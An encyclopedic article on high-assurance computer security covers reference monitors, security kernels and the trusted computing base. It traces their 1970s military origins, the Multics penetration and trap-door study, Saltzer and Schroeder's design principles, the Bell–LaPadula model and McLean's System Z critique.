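# Security kernels, reference monitors and the trusted computing base: design principles for high-assurance systems

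## What are a reference monitor, a security kernel and a trusted computing base?

A security kernel is the hardware and software in a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to read or change something and refuses the attempts that the rules forbid. It implements a more abstract idea, the reference monitor. The trusted computing base, or TCB, includes the kernel and everything else that must work correctly for the rules to hold. Researchers working for the US military shaped all three ideas in the 1970s and early 1980s, when many people shared one large machine and some had no right to see what others had stored on it.

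On a shared computer, programs belonging to different people use the same memory and discs, and the operating system (the software that runs the machine and allocates its resources) has to keep them apart. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972), writing for a panel of experts that advised the US Air Force, judged that the controls in commercial systems could contain accidents but little else. The designers of those systems had never planned for a malicious user, meaning someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the system.

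### Subjects, objects and policies

A subject is an active party, such as a user or a running program. An object is something a subject acts on, such as a file, a region of memory or a printer. A running program is a subject when it opens a file and an object when another program stops it, which is why Anderson counted subjects among the objects.

A security policy is the set of rules that determines which subjects may do what to which objects. The rules come from outside the machine, from laws, regulations or an employer's decision about who handles the payroll. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a US Department of Defense standard for grading computer systems known as the Orange Book, therefore states that a system is secure only with respect to a specific policy. A policy must let the right people in and keep everyone else out, but the computer scientist Butler Lampson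 observed in *Computer Security in the Real World* that the first requirement gets much more attention. People who have too little access complain at once because they cannot do their work, while too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack.

Assurance is the evidence that a system enforces its policy. Lampson matched security terms to ordinary engineering ones: policy is the specification, mechanism is the implementation, and assurance is correctness. A system can have plenty of mechanism and little assurance. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the add-on security packages of the early 1970s had elaborate schemes for passwords and for labelling printed output, but a competent programmer could still reach any data he liked.

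### One request, checked

A reference is any attempt by a subject to get at an object. The reference monitor is the idea of a checker that stands between all subjects and all objects and approves or refuses each reference. To express the rules, Anderson used a table that he took from the computer scientists Graham and Denning, the access matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Suppose that Alice is a payroll clerk and Bob an engineer, and that both use the same machine:

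| | Payroll file | Bob's file |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's programs | read, write | write |
| Bob's programs | nothing | read, write |

Bob's program now tries to write to the payroll file. The hardware blocks ordinary programs from driving the disc directly, so the program has to ask the operating system. Its request switches the processor into a privileged mode and starts the checker. The checker looks up the user on whose behalf the program is running in its own records, rather than relying on the program for this information. It then has the triple (Bob's program, payroll file, write) and looks in the matching cell. The cell is empty, so the checker refuses the request and the program gets an error. The same request from Alice's program succeeds.

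All of this assumes that the machine knows who Bob is. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) separates two things a monitor needs: authentication, which establishes who made a request, and authorisation, which establishes who may perform that operation on the object. If Bob uses Alice's stolen password, the monitor will check Alice's row and approve anything she is permitted to do. Anderson acknowledged that the concept relies on something else to identify users, guard the building, protect the communication lines and keep the hardware working.

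### The three requirements

Anderson called an implementation of the reference monitor a "reference validation mechanism" and set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it and know that they have done so completely. The purpose of each requirement is clear from what Bob could do if a designer neglected it.

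The first problem is tampering. The access matrix is data stored in memory or on disc. If Bob's program can write to that location, it can put "write" into his empty cell, and when he asks again the checker will approve the request while working as designed. His program could also overwrite the checker's code with a version that approves everything.

If Bob cannot tamper with the checker, he can look for a way around it. Operating systems have service routines that copy or print files, and in many designs these run with the checks switched off because they have to reach everybody's data. Bob can ask the copying service to copy a doctored file over the payroll file. Anderson noted that on most machines of 1972 such a service could not determine who had called it, so it could not apply Bob's limits to his request. The second requirement is also called complete mediation. Anderson added as a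 corollary that if designers suspend the check for a program, that program becomes part of the security machinery and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. A program whose job requires such an exemption is called a trusted subject. The copying service should not be one, because it needs only the rights of whoever called it. Giving it more breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each program holds only the rights its task needs, so that an error or an attack does limited damage.

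A checker that nobody can alter or bypass can still contain an error. Suppose Bob's program asks to write to Bob's own file, which it is allowed to do, and supplies a starting position and a length. The checker adds the two numbers and compares the sum with the end of the file. If Bob chooses numbers so large that the sum overflows and wraps round to a small value, the comparison succeeds and the data is written past the end of his file, into the payroll records. The matrix and the lookup were correct, but one line of arithmetic was wrong. Somebody can study every line of arithmetic in a checker of a few hundred lines, but nobody will do so in one of several hundred thousand.

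Unlike the other two requirements, smallness therefore blocks no attack by itself. Without it, though, nobody can find out whether the mechanism is correct and always invoked, and so nobody has grounds for certifying the system. Anderson never gave a number for how small the mechanism must be, but in his second volume he explained that it should be small enough to test exhaustively if necessary, and capable of proof. By 1985 the Department of Defense required a "sufficiently simple organization and complexity" instead of small size as such.

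Anderson's example of failure was the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but most of the operating system ran on users' behalf in a state that suspended this check, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS III as a whole counts as the checker, then the checker had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. On tampering, Anderson simply pointed to the record of successful break-ins, and added that similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

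The three requirements still appear almost word for word in entry AC-25 of the current US catalogue of security controls. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a web copy of the entry, the control is not in any of the baselines, the default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation gets a reference monitor only if it chooses to require one.

### Who may change the rules

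A checker that meets all three requirements still enforces only the rules that people give it, and systems differ in who may change those rules. Under discretionary access control, users decide who may use the things they control. Bob gave Alice permission to write to his file, for example, and he can take it away. Under mandatory access control, the rules hold for the whole system, and neither users nor their programs can relax them. In the military version, the system compares the information's label, such as Secret, with the person's clearance. The Department of Defense wanted both kinds of control together, so that a person would need the clearance and also a reason to see the particular document.

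The difference matters most when a program secretly misuses the permissions of the person running it. Suppose Bob writes a calculator with hidden code that copies the payroll file into Bob's file when Alice runs it. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. In the table above, Alice's programs may read the payroll file and write to Bob's file, so a discretionary checker correctly approves both steps and the salaries leak. A mandatory rule can prevent this. If the payroll file is labelled "confidential" and Bob's file is not, the system can stop any program working at the confidential level from writing to an unlabelled file, whatever Alice's permissions are. The Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s is a mathematical formulation of such rules.

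Even then, the calculator could send Bob information by filling up the disc to signal a one and freeing the space to signal a zero, while a program of Bob's keeps checking how much space is left. This is a covert channel, a way of sending information through something not meant for communication. It is hard for the monitor to stop because neither program asks for an object it isn't allowed to access.

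### Why passing tests is weak evidence

An obvious way to get assurance is to hire skilled people to break in and see whether they succeed. The Pentagon's contractors were already doing this in 1972, with groups that went by the name of tiger teams, and Anderson thought the exercise showed very little. The results depended on who was on the team. Fixing the flaws that a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed, the only honest conclusion was that the security of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed.)

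Tests sample only a few of the enormous number of states a program can be in. Ordinary use also visits few of them, which is how, in Lampson's account, a system can have thousands of bugs and many happy users. An attacker searches for the states that ordinary use never reaches and drives the system into one of them. For example, payroll work will never involve a file position large enough to overflow the machine's arithmetic, but an attacker will soon try one.

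Thorough testing narrows the gap without closing it. The paper *seL4*, about an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, has a neat example, a single line of the programming language C:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of this line and take both branches, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But the program divides by zero in one branch when x = 0 and y = −1, and in the other when x = −1 and y = 0. A decent tester would think of trying zero here, but nobody can be sure of having thought of everything in a large program. Testing every input is impractical even for this one line. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion possible combinations, and a machine checking a billion a second would need more than five centuries. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof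 that a program meets a precise specification, covers all the cases at once, which is why it is appealing to make the checker small enough to prove.

### From the kernel to the trusted computing base

The security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. Anderson's earlier definition covered only the software, and he expected the kernel to include some programs closely related to the access checker, such as those that maintain users' permissions. The Department of Defense later defined the kernel with the phrase he had written for the reference validation mechanism, "that combination of hardware and software which implements the reference monitor concept". In that later usage, "security kernel" and "reference validation mechanism" are nearly synonymous.

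An operating system's kernel is the software that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware gives no protection against its mistakes. It is distinct from a security kernel, and in a conventional system it contains a great deal of code that has nothing to do with checking access. A microkernel is an attempt to bring the two closer together by keeping only the bare minimum in privileged mode and running drivers, file systems and other services as ordinary isolated programs.

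Even a perfect security kernel cannot protect the payroll file by itself. The file's security also depends on the program that checks passwords, the processor, and any trusted subject exempt from the rules. Together with the kernel, these make up the trusted computing base (TCB), which has two standard definitions. The Orange Book defines it as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", both hardware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Lampson and colleagues defined it in 1992 as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security.

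The first definition identifies parts by their job, and the second by what happens when they go wrong. A disc driver is not a protection mechanism, so it falls outside the first definition, but if it runs in privileged mode it meets the second, because a bug in it can overwrite the payroll file. In practice the two definitions cover nearly the same parts, because the Department of Defense also required that nobody should need to trust any part outside the TCB, which means the TCB must include the driver.

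The main disagreement is over size. The Department of Defense wanted to grade commercial products that had no security kernel, so it let "TCB" mean anything from a kernel to an entire system. Every system it graded therefore had a TCB, which could be very large. For Lampson and colleagues, a TCB is small by definition, and a designer has to work to get one. In their example, anyone can store or carry a digitally signed message, because the recipient will detect tampering when checking the signature. The disc and the network are therefore outside the TCB, which contains only the checking code and the keys. They also qualified the claim that failures outside the TCB are harmless, since such a failure may make the system refuse access it should have granted, though it must never make the system grant access it should have refused.

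A second difference is whether the TCB includes the information administrators enter. The Department of Defense treats correct entries as a condition for the TCB to do its work, not as part of it, so if an administrator enters Bob as a payroll clerk by mistake, the TCB has not failed. Lampson's later paper explicitly defines the TCB as the hardware, software and setup information on which security depends, and by that definition the TCB has failed. His definition is more useful for working out what could go wrong, since a wrong entry can give Bob the payroll file just as a bug can.

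The TCB also changes with the policy. Lampson imagined an office network whose only rule is that its machines may browse the web and use no other internet service. Its TCB is only the firewall, the device that filters traffic at the network's edge. A second rule, that no downloaded software may run, adds the browser on every machine and its settings to the TCB. On a Unix machine where users may read the system's directories and change only their own, the TCB includes the hardware, the operating system's kernel, the file of user accounts, the permissions on the directories, and every program that can write to a system directory.

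## Where did these ideas come from?

Until the mid-1960s, a computer that handled secret files usually served one person at a time. Operators could run a secret job by itself and clear the machine before the next one. Time-sharing ended this by letting many people work at terminals at once, with their programs in memory together. Only the operating system kept the programs apart. Anderson noted that invisible software controls had replaced manual ones that a security officer could see.

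The military usually protected classified data on a shared computer by clearing every user for the most secret item on the machine. This was expensive and often excessive. Two Air Force commands estimated that less than one per cent of the data on their planned systems was classified. An organisation could also end up building a vault and installing encryption equipment for a terminal that handled only unclassified work.

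### What the first task force could not solve

In 1967 military bases and contractors were buying more and more shared computers, although security rules prohibited them from using these machines for classified work. That autumn the Pentagon assembled a task force under the Defense Science Board, its scientific advisory body. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, chaired the task force, and its members came from the intelligence agencies, industry and universities.

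The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (February 1970) judged that existing technology could provide acceptable security in a closed environment, where cleared users worked at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not in an open one, where uncleared users worked at unprotected terminals. It suggested that a machine might alternate between the two environments, and that a team of specialists should assess each system individually.

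Anderson, who sat on the technical panel, later explained that the members found the problem poorly understood and so recommended less research than they had planned. He also thought their list of security features might have done harm, because the features were necessary but not sufficient.

### From a malicious user to a small kernel

The Air Force began a study of the open environment in February 1972. Major Roger Schell managed the study, and Anderson's company ran it with a panel of ten, which met six times. Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve University chaired the panel. He, Anderson and Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency (NSA) had worked on the earlier task force. The other members were Hilda Faust of the NSA, Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, Clark Weissman and Bruce Peters of the System Development Corporation, Eldred Nelson of the engineering company TRW, Charles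 Rose of Case Western Reserve, and Melvin Conway, a consultant.

The panel first decided that the most important danger was a malicious user. Security officers who refused to mix classification levels on one machine often cited accidental disclosure, but the panel found this unconvincing. By informal accounts, accidents happened less often on shared computers than with paper documents, and the person who saw the secret was usually harmless. The officers really feared an agent who obtained a low clearance, got a job and used the computer to reach everything above his level. The term "malicious user" covered both this agent and a disgruntled employee, and avoided arguments about motive. The panel judged the existing defences against outsiders to be broadly adequate.

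The panel then traced the malicious user's opportunities to the hardware. A typical processor, like the one that ran GCOS III, had an ordinary state that confined a program to its own stretch of memory and a supervisor state that did not. An operating-system routine that needed to read a single value from a user's memory had to enter the supervisor state, because there was no state in between. So designers put nearly all of the operating system there, which made the supervisor 100,000 instructions or more, any of which could reach any data. A single mistake could compromise the whole machine, and nobody could check that many instructions, let alone all the orders in which they might run.

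Repairing known flaws did not help much. After one successful break-in, engineers made over 250 changes to a large operating system, which took ten to fifteen person-years including testing. Anderson estimated that an attacker could find a new flaw in a system repaired this way within three months, at a total cost of about $8,000, compared with less than $3,000 for an unrepaired system. The panel based these estimates on experience rather than measurement.

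The alternative was to reduce the amount of code that needed unlimited access, so the panel turned to machines with descriptors. A descriptor is a protected entry that records where one object is in memory and what kinds of access to it are permitted. Each running program has a table of descriptors, which the processor checks whenever the program refers to memory. The same table can confine the operating system. For example, when Bob's program calls the copying service, the service runs with Bob's table and cannot access the payroll file.

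Most of the operating system would then need no special trust. The rest formed the core of the security kernel: the record of who may use what, the programs that maintain it, and the code that builds the descriptor tables. Anderson expected this core to be far smaller than a whole operating system, but he admitted that its size and complexity were still guesswork.

The panel had doubts about the Burroughs 6700, even though it used descriptors, because it left some of them where a user's program could alter them. The panel also considered giving each user a simulated computer, or virtual machine, which separated users well but made sharing files awkward. For the prototype it preferred Multics, a time-sharing system that ran on Honeywell's descriptor hardware and had already proved useful. The engineers would first write a formal model of what "secure" meant, then design a kernel to match it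 and fit the rest of Multics around the kernel.

### Who deserves the credit

Anderson wrote that the reference monitor concept and its three requirements derived from a 1969 paper by Lampson and a 1972 paper by Graham and Denning. Their models described which programs may use which objects, in part through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name an object and grant the right to use it.

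Two years later Schell and his colleague Paul Karger credited the panel with introducing the reference monitor. The two accounts are compatible, because the earlier papers supplied the subjects, objects and access matrix, and the panel turned them into a standard that a whole system had to meet to be certified.

Schell's share is harder to establish. Anderson thanked him for his contributions without listing them. In his history *B2 Security Evaluation*, Van Vleck, one of the Multics designers, credits research that Schell led with producing explicit models of how the government protects classified documents. The safest conclusion is that the panel and its sponsor developed the kernel together, building on ideas from academic research.

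### Breaking into Multics

Multics was the best available test of whether a carefully designed system could already securely serve users with different clearances. Its developers planned it in 1965 as a "computer utility", a large machine serving customers who might have conflicting interests, and made security a main goal from the start. The Air Force wanted it for a Pentagon computing centre whose users ranged from uncleared to Top Secret. Between March 1972 and June 1973, Karger and Schell examined whether it was suitable for this use, and they reported their findings in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974).

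The Air Force offered to work with Honeywell on improving Multics, but Honeywell replied that the system was secure enough. Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force commissioned a security evaluation of Multics to show that improvements were necessary. The evaluators therefore had a motive to look for flaws, but they demonstrated the flaws they reported by exploiting them.

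Karger and Schell set out to find one weakness each in the hardware, software and operating procedures of Multics, and to exploit it without the staff noticing, as a spy would. They practised on a Multics machine at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, before attacking the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the effort took less than half of one person's time.

To test the hardware, they wrote a program called the subverter, which tried one security-sensitive operation every minute for 1,100 hours. No component failed, but the experiments revealed an arrangement of instructions that made the processor skip its access check, so a program could read or write data it had no right to access. Honeywell said informally that engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then copied it to every other site.

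One of the software flaws let a user get past an access check even though the system performed it. A user's program could call a privileged routine and pass it a pointer giving the address where the routine should store its answer. The system first followed the pointer to confirm that the user was allowed to write there. Karger and Schell built a pointer that moved to a new address each time it was followed, so the check led to a permitted location and the privileged routine then wrote to a forbidden one.

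The other two software flaws came from changes that had seemed harmless. The designers had allowed a privileged routine to run where users could call it directly, to speed up error handling, and a user could make it jump to almost any point in privileged code. They had also unlocked a register (a small storage location inside the processor) for the convenience of language designers, but never finished reviewing the code that depended on its being locked. Karger and Schell guessed correctly that the review had missed something.

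Any of these flaws let them overwrite the stored name that Multics used to decide what a person was allowed to do. They could then act as the system administrator while the list of logged-in users still showed their real identity. The checker worked correctly but looked up the wrong person's row of the access matrix. They also reset the dates recording when files had last changed, so the audit trail didn't show the changes. They copied the password file mostly for completeness, since anyone able to reach it could already reach everything else.

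Karger and Schell estimated that the break-ins took no more than 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, not counting the work of writing the subverter or unscrambling the stored passwords. They judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done it using the public program listings. When one failed attempt crashed the MIT machine, the staff blamed a disc error.

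Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, enforced more of the protection in hardware and closed all of these holes. Karger and Schell found a new one in less than five hours. In September 1973 they used it to print an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, and Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March. By then MIT was keeping its own list of holes. In February 1974 the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer sent colleagues, including Schell, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), which covered only verified problems that nobody had yet fixed.

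### The trap door

Because engineers can repair a flaw once they know about it, Karger and Schell asked how a professional attacker would keep his access. They concluded that he would plant a trap door, a hidden piece of code that lets its author in. They altered a routine in the most privileged part of Multics so that it behaved normally unless the caller supplied a secret 72-bit key. With the key, the caller could copy any word in memory to any other location.

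They changed the compiled code but not the source code, so a programmer reading the listings would not see the change. They also reset the dates on the altered files. The trap door took effect when the staff next built the system from its library.

Testing has almost no chance of finding such a trap door, because a 72-bit key has nearly five thousand billion billion possible values, and a machine trying a billion a second would need about 150,000 years to go through them. Rebuilding the system from its source text would remove the trap door, but Karger and Schell described a way around this. An attacker could alter the compiler, the program that translates source text into machine instructions, so that it inserted the trap door whenever it compiled the operating system. The altered compiler would also insert the alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Karger and Schell did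 not build such a compiler, but Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later did. He described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture and credited an "unknown Air Force document" for the idea.

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether a manufacturer would deliver a trap door to its customers. They planted one in the 6180 software at MIT, disarmed so that one instruction had to be changed before it became dangerous, and later confirmed that Honeywell had shipped it to the Pentagon. By their account, it was discovered about a year after their report came out, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. According to the developers' website, Multicians, no back door was ever discovered in a 6180. The two accounts may differ partly over whether disarmed code counts as a back door. Karger and Schell's is more specific, and they planted the code themselves.

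Karger and Schell used the term subversion for attacks in which the attacker plants a flaw in the protection mechanism instead of looking for an existing one. In 1972 Anderson had warned that customers installed manufacturers' updates without question, though he noted that nobody had evidence of a planted trap door. Karger and Schell showed that the attack worked and was cheap, and they considered this far more important than any individual flaw. A trap door planted at the manufacturer reaches every customer, not just a single site such as MIT, and that includes customers with guarded buildings and cleared staff. The requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof must therefore also cover the people and machines that produce it, its delivery to the customer, and every later update.

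Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was unsafe for open use. They thought it could serve a group in which everyone had at least a Secret clearance, provided that all data were labeled and the code was thoroughly reviewed. The Air Force would have to rebuild it around a security kernel before using it more openly, and a project to do so soon began.

### Eight principles from MIT

Saltzer, who had served on the Ware task force's technical panel, and Schroeder, a fellow Multics researcher, published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The paper set out eight design principles drawn from experience, because no complete method existed for building a large system without security flaws. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed computer-security students the original page.

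| Principle | Meaning | Example | Implied by the three requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | One routine checks permissions for all files, so a reviewer has one routine to read | Yes, by smallness |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | A new employee can open nothing until someone adds her name | No |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | A clerk who loses his job at noon cannot read at one o'clock a file he opened that morning | Yes, by constant checking |
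| Open design | Do not rely on keeping the design secret | Anyone may know how a lock works, because only the key is secret | No |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where possible | A safe-deposit box opens only with the customer's key and the bank's | No |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the rights it needs | A backup program can read files but cannot change them | Partly, since fewer privileged programs need analysis |
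| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery between users as possible | Each user runs a private copy of a sorting program, so a fault in it harms one person | Partly, since the shared part stays smaller |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Sharing a file with one colleague takes one step, so nobody opens it to the whole office | No |

Saltzer and Schroeder credited Glaser with suggesting fail-safe defaults in 1965. The principle makes use of a pattern Lampson described, in which people report having too little access but overlook having too much. Because access is denied unless a rule allows it, a forgotten rule locks someone out, and the mistake soon comes to light.

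Saltzer and Schroeder also extended complete mediation, the rule that every access must be checked, to startup, crash recovery and maintenance. Designers often save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, but Saltzer and Schroeder advised suspicion of this because the result may be out of date once someone's rights change.

Of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, open design was the most likely to meet resistance, and they acknowledged that people used to military security might object. Those critics agreed that a mechanism should not depend on secrecy, but argued that hiding the design still made an attack harder and more likely to be detected. Saltzer and Schroeder replied that a widely distributed system will not stay secret anyway, and that publishing its design lets outsiders review it. The Multics evaluation supports both sides to some extent, since the public listings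 helped Karger and Schell find the flaws and would have helped a spy just as much.

Tamper-proofing, the first of Anderson's requirements, is not listed separately among the eight principles. Anderson's requirements are conditions for certifying a mechanism, so a system that breaks any of them fails certification. The principles are advice about where errors tend to arise, and a system can follow all eight and still be impossible to certify.

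### Thirty years later

In 2002, Karger and Schell believed that security had become worse. One of their examples was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. Buffer overflows were then one of the most common ways to break into a computer, but there were essentially none in the published record of Multics. Its developers used PL/I, a language that required programmers to declare a maximum length for text and cut off any excess, and its hardware prevented data from being run as code.

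The most privileged part of Multics in 1973 occupied about 628 kilobytes, which people then considered very large. An estimate put SELinux, the NSA's security addition to Linux, at 1,767 kilobytes, including a sample set of rules but not Linux itself. The comparison is rough because it mixes code with rules, but including Linux would have widened the gap.

Karger and Schell were harshest about relying on friendly hackers to test a system, which Anderson had already faulted, and added that such testing was useless against a trap door that opened only to a secret key. They argued that security kernels were a practical alternative, citing examples built since the 1970s, including GEMSOS, which Schell had helped to design. Manufacturers said customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said no major manufacturer had ever offered it to them. Karger and Schell found it unthinkable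 that another thirty years could pass without either products that used what researchers already knew or disasters severe enough to deprive society of much of the value of computers.

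## How does a security kernel enforce a policy?

A security kernel enforces a policy in two stages. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel's software compares the request with the rules. If the rules allow it, the kernel records the decision in a table that the processor reads. From then on, the hardware checks every reference to that file's memory without running any kernel code. The software check can be slow and thorough because it runs only once per opening, but the hardware check must be simple because it runs at every reference.

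### What the hardware does

The processor prevents ordinary programs from driving devices or altering the tables that control memory. A program can reach the privileged level only through a call instruction that enters the kernel at a point the kernel has defined. Without this restriction, a program could jump into the middle of the kernel and bypass the check, much as Karger and Schell did through the error-handling routine in Multics.

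The processor enforces the policy when it translates addresses. On a machine with descriptors, a program refers to memory by segment number and offset, never by real address. If it asks for segment 5, word 300, the processor looks up entry 5 in that program's descriptor table. Suppose the entry holds a starting address of 40,000, a length of 2,000 and permission to read. The processor confirms that 300 is less than 2,000 and that the instruction is a read, then fetches word 40,300. An attempt to write there, or to read word 2,500, stops the program and starts the kernel. If the payroll file has no entry in the table, the program has no way to address it.

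Only the kernel may change these tables, so when someone loses a permission, the kernel must delete both the descriptor and the entry in the access matrix. Otherwise, a file that is already open will stay open.

Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, called this division of labour the Object Monitor Assumption. It assumes that the hardware confines each program to the accesses that the kernel has recorded. Every proof about the kernel's rules depends on this assumption, which was false on the Multics machine that Karger and Schell attacked.

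Devices can also break memory isolation. Many copy data straight into memory, which is called direct memory access, and on most machines in the early 1980s they used real addresses that bypassed the translation hardware. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) explains that conventional kernels therefore had to handle all input and output themselves, which made them much more complicated.

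### What has to be inside the kernel

A function belongs in the kernel if an error in it could break the policy no matter how the rest of the system behaves. Anderson's panel had already put the permission records and the code that builds descriptor tables there. The kernel also needs the code that switches the processor from one program to another, since it handles the private data of both, and the code that clears memory before giving it to a new owner. Compilers, editors and most of the code for naming and organising files can run outside the kernel, because the hardware confines them like any other program.

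Moving a function out of the kernel does not always remove the need to trust it. In UCLA Secure Unix, a research system of the 1970s, the kernel enforced whatever permissions a separate program, the policy manager, had set. This made the kernel simpler, but an error in the policy manager could still give Bob the payroll file, so the manager remained in the trusted computing base.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules

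Military kernels needed a precise statement of what to enforce. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, supplied the first version of one at MITRE and refined it over the next three years. Their model gives every object a label with two parts. The first is a level: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The second is a set of categories, which are subject areas such as NATO or Nuclear. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

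(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

(Secret, {NATO, Nuclear}) dominates (Confidential, {NATO}). Neither (Top Secret, {NATO}) nor (Secret, {Nuclear}) dominates the other, because each has a category that the other lacks.

Every subject has a clearance, which is fixed, and a current level, which the clearance must dominate. Alice may hold a Secret clearance and choose to work at Unclassified for the morning. The model lists the accesses open at any moment as triples of subject, object and mode. In read mode a subject can only see the object, in append mode it can only add to it, and in write mode it can do both. A state of the system is secure if every open access satisfies three conditions:

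- **Simple security property:** for read or write, the subject's clearance dominates the object's label.
- **\*-property** (pronounced "star-property"): for read, the subject's current level dominates the object's label. For append, the object's label dominates the current level. For write, the two are equal.
- **Discretionary security property:** the mode appears in the access matrix for that subject and object.

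The simple security property comes from the rules for paper documents, but the \*-property has no counterpart there. Mahoney (1978), in *Revision of DoD ADP Security Directives*, explained that the military trusts a cleared officer not to copy a secret into an unclassified memo. That trust does not extend to a program running on his behalf, and verifying programs is so laborious that all but a few must be treated as untrusted.

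Dominance is transitive, so if an untrusted program can read one object and alter another, the second object's label must dominate the first's. Information can then move only upwards. Bell and LaPadula first wrote the rule as a comparison between pairs of open objects. They later introduced the current level so that the kernel could compare each new object with one label.

The rules protect only secrecy. For example, they allow an Unclassified program to append rubbish to a Secret file it cannot read. Kenneth Biba later extended them to deal with unauthorised changes.

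Bell and LaPadula then proved the Basic Security Theorem. A system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every transition opens no access that would break the conditions and closes any existing access that would break them after the change. The proof is by induction. The first state is secure, and each permitted transition leads from one secure state to another, so every reachable state is secure. A refusal is the easiest case because the state doesn't change. In an example from lecture slides by UC Davis (2026), a subject working at High asks to write to a Low object, and the system refuses.

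### System Z

The theorem also holds for systems that nobody would call secure. McLean (1987) demonstrated this in *Reasoning About Security Models* with an imaginary machine, System Z. When a subject requests any access, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest label, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access. The simple security property and the \*-property then hold because all labels are equal, and the discretionary property holds because the matrix contains the permission. System Z therefore satisfies all three properties even though it grants every request.

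McLean traced the fault to Bell and LaPadula's definition of a safe transition as one that leads to a secure state. Under that definition, the theorem can be proved even if the definition of a secure state is wrong. He proposed defining safe transitions independently of secure states, with a rule that a single step may open an access or change a label but not both.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that McLean had misunderstood the model's purpose. It was an engineer's abstraction, like Newton's account of the planets, that covered three aspects of security and was not meant to define security as a whole. A designer who finds System Z's rule in a system can remove it, or keep it for a good reason. Bell imagined a computer, carried on the backs of forward observers, that overwrites every file and relabels the blank files Unclassified if the enemy is about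 to capture it. He added that numerous accredited systems had such a function.

Bell also pointed to a missing condition, tranquillity. Its strong form forbids any change to labels, while its weak form allows changes only at the request of a subject authorised to make them. McLean had anticipated this defence and rejected it because the definitive 1976 version of the model did not mention tranquillity and included a rule that violated it. Bell answered that the first report of 1973 had contained the principle. He and LaPadula had wanted to study changing labels, but were told at a project meeting to leave them out.

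McLean is right that the theorem is not evidence of security, and Bell himself conceded that inductiveness is a convenience, not a justification. The repair is simple to state, as Bell says, but McLean's own version is incomplete. His definition allows one step that lowers the label of a closed file and a second that opens it, without saying who may take the first. Whichever definition a designer chooses, keeping information secret depends on who can change labels.

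### A Trojan horse meets the rules

Suppose that labels stay fixed, Alice has a Secret clearance and Bob has none. The file "plans" has the label (Secret, {NATO}), and the matrix lets Alice read it and Bob do nothing. Bob owns an Unclassified file, "notes", and has given Alice permission to append to it. Alice runs his Trojan-horse calculator while working at (Secret, {NATO}), and it makes two requests:

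| Request by the calculator | Access matrix alone | Access matrix and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read "plans" | Allowed, since Alice may read it | Allowed, since her current level dominates the file's label |
| Append to "notes" | Allowed, since Bob gave permission | Refused, since Unclassified does not dominate (Secret, {NATO}) |

Bob could try to get round the refusal by giving "notes" a Secret label, but then he could not read it.

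The calculator also fails if Alice runs it while working at Unclassified. It can open "notes", but it cannot read "plans", because the \*-property depends on her current level instead of her clearance.

A more careful attacker would have the calculator read the plans, close the file, lower its current level and then open "notes". The conditions as written seem to allow this because the two files are never open at the same time. The kernel can block it by treating the program's working memory as an object. The program holds that memory in write mode, which requires the memory's label to equal the program's current level, so the program cannot lower its level and keep what it has read.

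ADEPT-50, which the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s and installed in the Pentagon, had levels and categories and stopped users from reading above their clearance. It gave each new file the highest label its creator had accessed. But because it did not enforce the \*-property, a Trojan horse could still copy secrets into an existing Unclassified file.

Discretionary controls are also hard to reason about in advance. In 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of rules about granting permissions, whether a given user could ever acquire a given right. With fixed labels, this can be determined by comparing the user's label with the object's.

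The rule against writing to a lower level is inconvenient. If Alice is working at Secret, she must change to a lower level before she can write an Unclassified memo, even if the memo contains nothing sensitive.

### Covert channels

The calculator can still signal the plans to Bob by changing the amount of free disc space. The \*-property doesn't prevent this because it governs labelled objects, and the free-space count is a kernel variable that programs at every level can affect and observe. Rushby therefore insisted that a military kernel obey the policy itself as well as enforce it on other programs.

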